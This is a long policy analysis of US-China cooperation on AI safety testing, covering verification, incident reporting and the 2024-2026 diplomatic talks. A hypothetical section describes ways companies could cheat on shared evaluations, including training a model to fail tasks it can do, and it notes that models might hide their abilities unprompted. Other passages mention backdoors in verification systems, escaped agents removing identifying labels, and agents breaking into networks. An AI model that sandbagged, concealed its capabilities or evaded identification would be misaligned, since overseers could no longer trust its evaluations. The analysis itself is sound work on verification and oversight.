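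Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, perhaps including red lines, while standards bodies such as ISO handle the reliability and robustness of commercial products. This split is sensible because a dispute about weapons would not delay a standard for customer-service software. But progress on commercial standards would be little indication of whether the governments could agree on dangerous capabilities.

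### What is safe to work on together

Agreement on a subject doesn't make it safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues rated four kinds of joint technical work by the risks it would create for the countries involved:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
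| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

About 20 researchers made these ratings by judgement rather than measurement, and none is higher than moderate. Shared terms, incident categories and the outline of a safety framework would count as protocols, the safest group.

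Evaluations carry more risk, partly because a good tester has to bring out the best a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A tester who shares a technique like that also teaches the other side how to improve its models. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants to build that skill a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers.

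Mutual recognition would depend on verification research, because somebody has to confirm that a reported result is genuine. A country can allow checks without revealing everything. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. For AI, the two sides would have to agree in advance what a test may reveal about a model.

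### An illustration: one sealed test, two scores

Suppose an American and a Chinese company agree to test their best models for dangerous cyber skills. A neutral institute writes 200 tasks and seals them in a program. Each company runs the program on its own computers, and the two exchange only their total scores. The companies and numbers are invented.

The American model solves 130 tasks (65 percent) and the Chinese one 110 (55 percent). The companies have agreed that a model above 60 percent needs extra safeguards, so the American model appears to need them and the Chinese one doesn't.

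They have learned less than this suggests, because with only 200 tasks, chance could easily move either score by about 7 points. The American model's real success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 72 percent, and the Chinese model's from 48 to 62. Both ranges include the threshold, and the gap between the models could be almost nothing or nearly 20 points. The institute would need roughly 1,000 tasks to reduce the uncertainty in each score to about 3 points. Comparing answers task by task would also measure the gap more precisely, but it would reveal which skills each model has.

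The score reveals very little. A whole number from 0 to 200 fits in one byte, which is too small to hold a model's weights or training methods. But companies could use the scores to see roughly how far ahead or behind they are, which either government might prefer to keep secret.

The bigger risk is that the test itself leaks, because the company controls the computer its model runs on and can copy any tasks the model is given. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private. But these environments need hardware that both sides trust, and neither government is likely to trust the other country's chips. Under these conditions, tasks about pathogens would be too dangerous to send, though tasks about cyberattacks might be acceptable if they used only publicly known vulnerabilities.

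Either company could also cheat. The table shows what the Chinese company could report instead of its honest 110, but the American company could use the same methods.

| Method | Reported score | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a number | Any | A digital signature from the test program |
| Run last year's model | 60 | A digital fingerprint of the model's weights |
| Train the best model to fail 30 tasks it can do | 80 | Outsiders retrain the model to recover the skill |
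| Train the model on tasks copied from an earlier round | 180 | New tasks that nobody has seen |

A company that wanted to avoid extra safeguards would try to score low. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, it would try to score high, most obviously by using copied tasks.

A fingerprint proves that the company ran a particular file, but not that it has nothing better in-house, which is a serious weakness when American developers keep their strongest models private. Training a model to fail is also hard to detect. If the neutral institute reran 20 of the 120 tasks that the model had supposedly failed, on average about 5 would be tasks it could do, but a model trained to fail would fail them again. A model might even hide its ability without being told to, as both the Fudan researchers and TC260 warn.

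If the Chinese model had open weights and the American one did not, Beijing would learn more from the exchange than Washington would, because American testers could already check the Chinese score. American negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return, such as notice before a Chinese company releases the weights of a model above the threshold.

The test program needs protection too. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed verification system and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people who find flaws.

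### Joint tests without China

The British and American institutes and their partners already test models together. Ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member.

The network's first pilot tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The institutes used two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). They chose harmless topics because they mainly wanted to learn how differences in method affect results. The American and British institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release that December. In 2025 a larger group tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese,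 but no Chinese institute took part.

China had no obvious candidate for membership in November 2024 because CnAISDA did not launch until three months later. CnAISDA still does no testing of its own, so it could represent China at meetings but would need Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT to run the exercises. The existing members might also share less with each other if a Chinese institute joined.

Chinese testers don't need to join the network to check whether they get the same results. Inspect, Moonshot and Llama 3.1 are all free to download. Shanghai AI Lab could repeat the first exercise and publish its scores next to the network's.

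### Accepting each other's results

In March 2026, Zhou Bowen suggested only that his new TC260 working group explore mutual recognition. The suggestion still matters because Zhou also runs Shanghai AI Lab, and because the group's vice-chairs come from organisations that would have to take part, including CAICT and the national computer emergency team. Another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, an affiliation that would worry Western governments. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that Concordia AI has since joined the group.

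Chinese testers have not yet produced much that a foreign institute could recognise. CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models, and nobody can accept a certificate for an unnamed model. Shanghai AI Lab names the models it tests, but it also builds models that compete with them. A Chinese tester would need to name the model and version, describe the test in enough detail for others to repeat it, and let a foreign institute rerun a sample. American and British institutes would have to do the same for closed models, which would require the consent of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

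Graylin and colleagues report that several people who spoke to Graylin at WAIC in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. They raised the idea unprompted. The nuclear agency, though, has inspectors with legal rights of access and material they can weigh and seal. An AI agency would have neither at first, and a developer can copy a model in minutes.

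China and Europe may accept each other's test results sooner than China and the United States do. Chinese companies that want to sell their most capable models in the EU have to comply with the AI Act, and they would save money if European regulators accepted some tests done in China. The United States offers Chinese developers no comparable incentive. European regulators could start by accepting reliability tests and consider results on dangerous capabilities later.

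### Lessons from the Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships often sailed dangerously close to one another, and some collided. The agreement of 1972 set rules for their captains without requiring either country to give up any ships. Captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. The two navies also had to give notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft, and met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

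Graylin and colleagues describe the WAIC proposal to apply the idea to AI. It includes a common form for reporting incidents and agreed thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent.

But a captain could see the other ship and its flag, whereas Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in. A signed label identifying the company that runs an agent might serve the same purpose as the naval signals, since a victim would then know whom to call. Honest companies could use such labels, but criminals would certainly remove them, and an escaped agent might too.

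China's record at sea is less encouraging. In 1998 it signed a maritime safety agreement with the United States that set up regular meetings between the two militaries. Three years later a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan. Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. China objects to American patrols near its coast, so it has less interest in rules that would make them safer. Cooperation on AI may be easier, because neither government wants an escaped agent on its networks. Still, any technical arrangement should be able to continue during a political dispute, perhaps with a third country as host.

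### A pilot with public models

A different Cold War precedent is closer to what AI testers need. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Each country could compare its instruments with the other's on the same explosions. The experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, helped the two governments make progress on limiting nuclear tests.

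Testers could do something similar with two open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. Shanghai AI Lab and Britain's AISI would each run both models on the same 1,000 cyber tasks, all built from already public vulnerabilities. They would fix the computing budget and the tools in advance, then send their full results to an institute in Singapore before either saw the other's. The institute would publish the scores with the names of the models.

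Anyone could download the same weights, so nobody would have to trust a company's word about which model it had run. The pilot would also not need secret data or access to closed models, but China's planned export controls could hinder it if they covered tests for finding vulnerabilities.

With 1,000 tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points between two laboratories testing the same model. A larger gap would mean they were running the test differently, and they could check the records to find out why. If they still could not agree after a second attempt, mutual recognition would be premature even for public models.

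If the two laboratories did agree, they could repeat the exercise after each had tried to remove the models' safeguards. This test would be more useful for open-weight models but harder to share, because each laboratory would learn how good the other was at removing safeguards. The last stage would add one closed model from each country, tested under the sealed procedure with new tasks, and a neutral institute would rerun a sample. This stage would show whether companies were willing to submit their best models, which tests of public models cannot show.

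## What the two governments say and what their talks have produced

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Officials in both countries now talk openly about AI's dangers but have done less to address them. Shanghai AI Lab and Britain's AISI could compare scores on public models with little help from diplomats, but testing closed models, accepting each other's results and reporting serious incidents would all need government backing.

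### Xi Jinping on loss of control

In July 2026, Xi spoke in person at WAIC for the first time. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same passage, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably with American chip restrictions in mind. Near the end, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Most of the speech, published in English as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), covered other topics, such as economic growth, open source and help for developing countries.

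Specialists on Chinese policy paid attention to the terms "controllable" (可控) and "loss of control" (失控). Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can mean politically obedient, secure against hackers or free of foreign technology. "Loss of control" has a narrower meaning. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, that Xi had used such language in January about future technologies in general. She knows of no earlier speech in which he applied it to AI specifically.

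Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was struck by how prominent AI safety was. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech or mention it in a list. Nine days before WAIC, Xi had also told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) calls this change of tone an escalation. Lu thinks Chinese leaders worried less while Chinese models were far behind. Now that the models are close to the frontier, in her view, a government that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. She does not claim to know how much of the change is sincere.

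### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

In mid-November *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article on AI governance signed Qing Yuan. The journal's website summarised it on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (*Qiushi*, 2026), roughly "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". According to this summary, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival.

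Western safety researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI improving itself faster and faster. Thibodeau notes that some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Even so, Sheehan considers the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The sentence on human survival is a small part of the argument, at least as the digest presents it. It follows examples of deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The digest then turns to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the venture capital in AI. Thibodeau adds that the article doesn't call for slowing down, and that some may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

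Still, the editors kept the warning in a short digest 11 days after the article came out, so they presumably did not regard it as a slip. The digest also states that no single country can handle such cross-border risks alone. That statement is more useful than the warning to anyone proposing cooperation, because Labenz had come away from China thinking that officials were confident they could handle the risks alone.

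### Control by people or control by the Party

But when Chinese leaders talk about control, they may mean the Party's control over society. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (roughly, "Xi's great fear about AI"), sees China's drive to develop AI as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. Arcesati is not sure that the leadership worries about misaligned AI as Western researchers understand it. She points to an essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before Xi's speech, which suggested a broad idea of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power.

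Both readings can be right, since a party that wants complete control also has reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Chen was talking about political stability and the *Qiushi* article was about human survival, so neither is grounds for dismissing the other. But the two fears have led to very different amounts of regulation.

Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the Cyberspace Administration of China focused mainly on political content until the past two years or so, when it and the bodies under it began to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents. TC260's list of risks, which includes loss of control, now serves as a plan for new technical standards.

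Few of these newer concerns have led to requirements for developers. Lu says China places modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

### American words and American rules

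The American record has a similar gap. Trump has said both that superintelligence "may be too super" and that whoever wins AI wins. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). If the government calls every chatbot "super intelligence", officials will need another term for the far more capable AI that worries safety researchers.

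On the same day, the White House announced the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Trump's order is meant to bring state rules under federal oversight.

Washington's restrictions on China, by contrast, are binding. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. Four days later the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,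 Bessent says* (2026).

A Chinese sceptic could therefore say that when American officials talk about safety, they mean America's lead, just as an American sceptic says that Chinese officials mean the Party's power. Each is partly right. Bessent may sincerely believe that a larger American lead makes the world safer, but a developer in Hangzhou will notice only that it can rent fewer chips. Both governments have been much more willing to regulate what they already wanted to control than to make their own developers prove that a frontier model is safe.

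### Five meetings and two sets of accounts

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Xi and President Biden had agreed to such talks the previous November. Since then, the two governments have described their meetings in noticeably different ways:

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI; wanted the UN as the main channel for AI governance | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China |
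| Lima, November 2024 | People must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "Constructive exchange" and an agreement to start a dialogue, with no subject given | A dialogue on keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | The same channel, and agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
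| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi called for coordination on AI risks and for human control of AI | "Joint guardrails", and people involved in major military decisions |

The Lima agreement is still the clearest result. Biden and Xi endorsed the same commitment, and both governments published it. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing it, although officials had six months of other contacts in which they could have arranged it. The commitment also required little of either country, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war. It doesn't cover the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response, and these could mislead the person who decides.

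Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, but he proposes two ways to build on the agreement. Other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, could make the same promise. China and the United States could also agree on more detailed ways to assess the risks, with red lines for particular uses. The second proposal would do more for safety, because it would have to deal with the warning systems.

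The official talks then stopped for two years. In early 2026, Chinese experts called for them to resume, including Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, at Davos in January and Fu Ying at the Munich Security Conference in February. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". After the visit, Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of its three most important achievements and thought they could start in four to eight weeks.

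They took about four months. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no details of the discussion. It was not counting the Geneva meeting, which took place under a different president and in a different format.

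Xi was in Washington that week on a state visit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the next day that the two countries had agreed to establish an AI dialogue, hold its next round in November and open a channel for AI incidents. Both governments therefore confirmed the main points, but issued no joint text specifying what they had promised.

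CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports the White House's statement that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese state media kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to be careful about any agreement that only one side has described.

### What happened in November

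Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump told the assembled leaders that day that he opposed global regulation of AI. He thought regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

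A day later Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but he did not say what the guardrails would be. He had not necessarily changed his mind, because a deal between two presidents is not a global rule.

Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would be much broader than the Lima agreement, which covers only nuclear weapons. It would also be weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves a machine's list of 50 targets in a minute. A government could also describe almost any strike as minor to avoid the limit on major actions.

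The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions. Xinhua attributes the statement on AI to Xi alone, whereas it explicitly reports that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

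China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since Chinese officials have supported human control in much the same terms for years. But the Chinese government's account does not mention the agreement, although its account of the Lima meeting did record the one made there. Until Beijing publishes a similar statement, the military agreement is best treated as the American account of what was said.

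It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying the two countries had launched a new dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)), but he could have meant the September agreement. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentioned a new round.

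By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place or produced a result. Officials may have met privately, counted the presidents' conversation as that round, or run late, as they did in the summer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical result of the September summit. Bessent said either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes, no public statement explains who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what would happen after an alert.

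Suppose an agent that a Chinese company runs on its own servers breaks into a hospital network in Ohio. For the channel to help the hospital, five things have to happen:

1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. It tells a Chinese regulator, although the news could cost it customers or its licence.
3. The regulator decides that the incident is serious enough to report to a rival government.
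4. An American official receives the warning and finds somebody who understands it.
5. The company shares enough technical detail for the hospital to get rid of the agent.

The two governments have announced a telephone line for the fourth step, but the first two steps depend on companies. A government channel would not have helped Hugging Face in the days before OpenAI recognised its own agents, because the government responsible for sending the warning might not have known about the incident either. Each country would need to make developers report such incidents quickly and protect those that do.

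Open-weight models make the first step harder. Moonshot cannot see what an agent does on someone else's computers, so it could not warn anyone about a downloaded copy of Kimi. Bessent's phrase about a country's own models also leaves unclear whether China would be responsible for that copy. An American company that spots the agent first may know much more about the incident than the Chinese developer does. The channel should therefore accept questions from the victim's country as well as reports from the developer's country.

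The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Experience with military lines is discouraging. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel would be more likely to work in a crisis if technical staff tested it every month with trivial incidents.

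### Who would speak for each country

Governments that are willing to talk still need suitable people to send. In his guide to possible Chinese counterparts, written after the May summit, Sheehan writes that the people who are best at talking to Americans often have little power at home, while those with power often lack the experience or desire to do so. He recommends different organisations for different subjects.

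| Subject | Chinese counterpart | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests and standards | Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces the rules, and answers to a Party commission under Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi | Looks inward, with little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| AI policy as a whole | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency | Coordinates the ministries and has close ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng | Outsiders can't tell how well the coordination works |
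| The long-term direction of AI | Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the top leaders on science | Has only an indirect role in current AI rules |
| International governance | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Runs China's AI diplomacy | Does not regulate Chinese developers |

Six Chinese organisations went to Geneva in 2024, led by the foreign ministry's department for North America. As far as Sheehan knows, the American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. He thinks the foreign ministry's arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's work on AI, would be a better leader than the North America department was.

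Sheehan considered He Lifeng the most logical counterpart for Bessent in the new talks because the two already negotiate on economic issues. The September session fits that expectation, since it took place within the trade consultations. This arrangement gives the AI talks access to senior officials who can reach their presidents. But it also puts safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, which Sheehan wants to keep separate from it, and it does not bring in anyone who knows how to test a model.

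The American government has the same difficulty. The Treasury leads the talks, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. An American tester who goes to Beijing to compare methods would come from the department that had just restricted China's access to computing power. Bessent has also publicly contrasted his department's views on chips with those of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, though he played down the differences after Shenzhen.

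A technical working group could avoid some of this. Sheehan suggests that the Cyberspace Administration could lead one on testing without leading the whole delegation. TC260 and the national computer emergency team could supply staff, with CAISI on the American side. Finding people who can speak freely would be harder for some subjects than for others. The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in tests for software vulnerabilities, and American intelligence agencies have much of the US expertise in that area. Testing whether a model resists shutdown would involve fewer secrets.

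CnAISDA is a possible host on the Chinese side, but a conversation with it alone might never reach the officials who write the rules. Sheehan reports that foreign experts had told China it would need a safety institute to be considered for the international network launched in November 2024. The resulting association is not formally part of the government, but people told him that it comes under the NDRC. He can't tell whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

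### WAICO and the United Nations

China has also set up an organisation that does not need American agreement. On 16 July 2026, governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. It will have 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) traces the idea through the two previous conferences, from a general declaration in 2024 to a 13-point action plan and a call for the new body in 2025.

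So far China has promised developing countries more practical help than safety rules. Over five years it will offer 5,000 places on AI training programmes, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that this will appeal to governments without frontier laboratories, which is most of them. She doubts that Beijing would extend its respect for diverse cultures to Taiwan, which is building its own language model to avoid depending on Chinese ones.

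In a parallel process at the UN, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, in August 2025. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel can assess evidence and member states can discuss it at the dialogue, but neither body can regulate developers. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members.

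WAICO does not openly challenge this process. In his speech, Xi asked governments to recognise the UN's important role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came to Shanghai and, according to a UN transcript, called WAICO the "natural development" of the governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand congratulated China on the signing. The ministry had good reason to emphasise the congratulations, but Guterres probably would not have attended if he saw WAICO as a threat to the UN.

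Schaefer sees WAICO as a counterweight to bodies led by Western countries, such as the Global Partnership on AI, and as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She won't be convinced it is gaining ground until a broader range of countries joins. WAICO would complement the UN's work by training engineers and sharing weather warnings. But if it wrote technical standards, 29 governments could present a text largely shaped by China as the developing world's view. WAICO may well try to write them, since Xi called for countries to align their rules and standards.

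Neither WAICO nor the UN can replace talks between China and the United States. WAICO has no authority over American developers, and the US government, which rejects global regulation, is unlikely to give the UN any. But the two organisations may be the only places where countries without frontier models can ask how China tests the systems it offers them.

### Where safety researchers have had a seat

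Safety researchers have mostly influenced official talks without taking part in them. The delegations that Sheehan lists for Geneva came from government and Party bodies, not universities or independent institutes. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI scientist, represented China at the 2023 Bletchley summit. China sent Zhang Guoqing, a more senior politician who oversees industry, to the 2025 Paris summit. Sending a higher-ranking official showed that Beijing took the meeting seriously, but Wu was probably better able to discuss how models fail.

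Researchers have more formal roles one level below the governments. Sheehan expects Zhou Bowen's working group at TC260 to become central to how the Chinese state handles frontier risks. The UN's scientific panel gives experts an official audience, as the *International AI Safety Report* already does. None of these roles lets a researcher tell both delegations that an agreement they are drafting could not be verified.

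The dialogue could change that without either government giving up much politically. Each could bring two or three testers to the next round, including at least one who does not work for a company that builds models. The testers could start by listing the facts an incident report must contain, such as the model's version, the tools it could use and the systems it reached. Officials would still decide when to send a report, but the people receiving it would be able to understand it.
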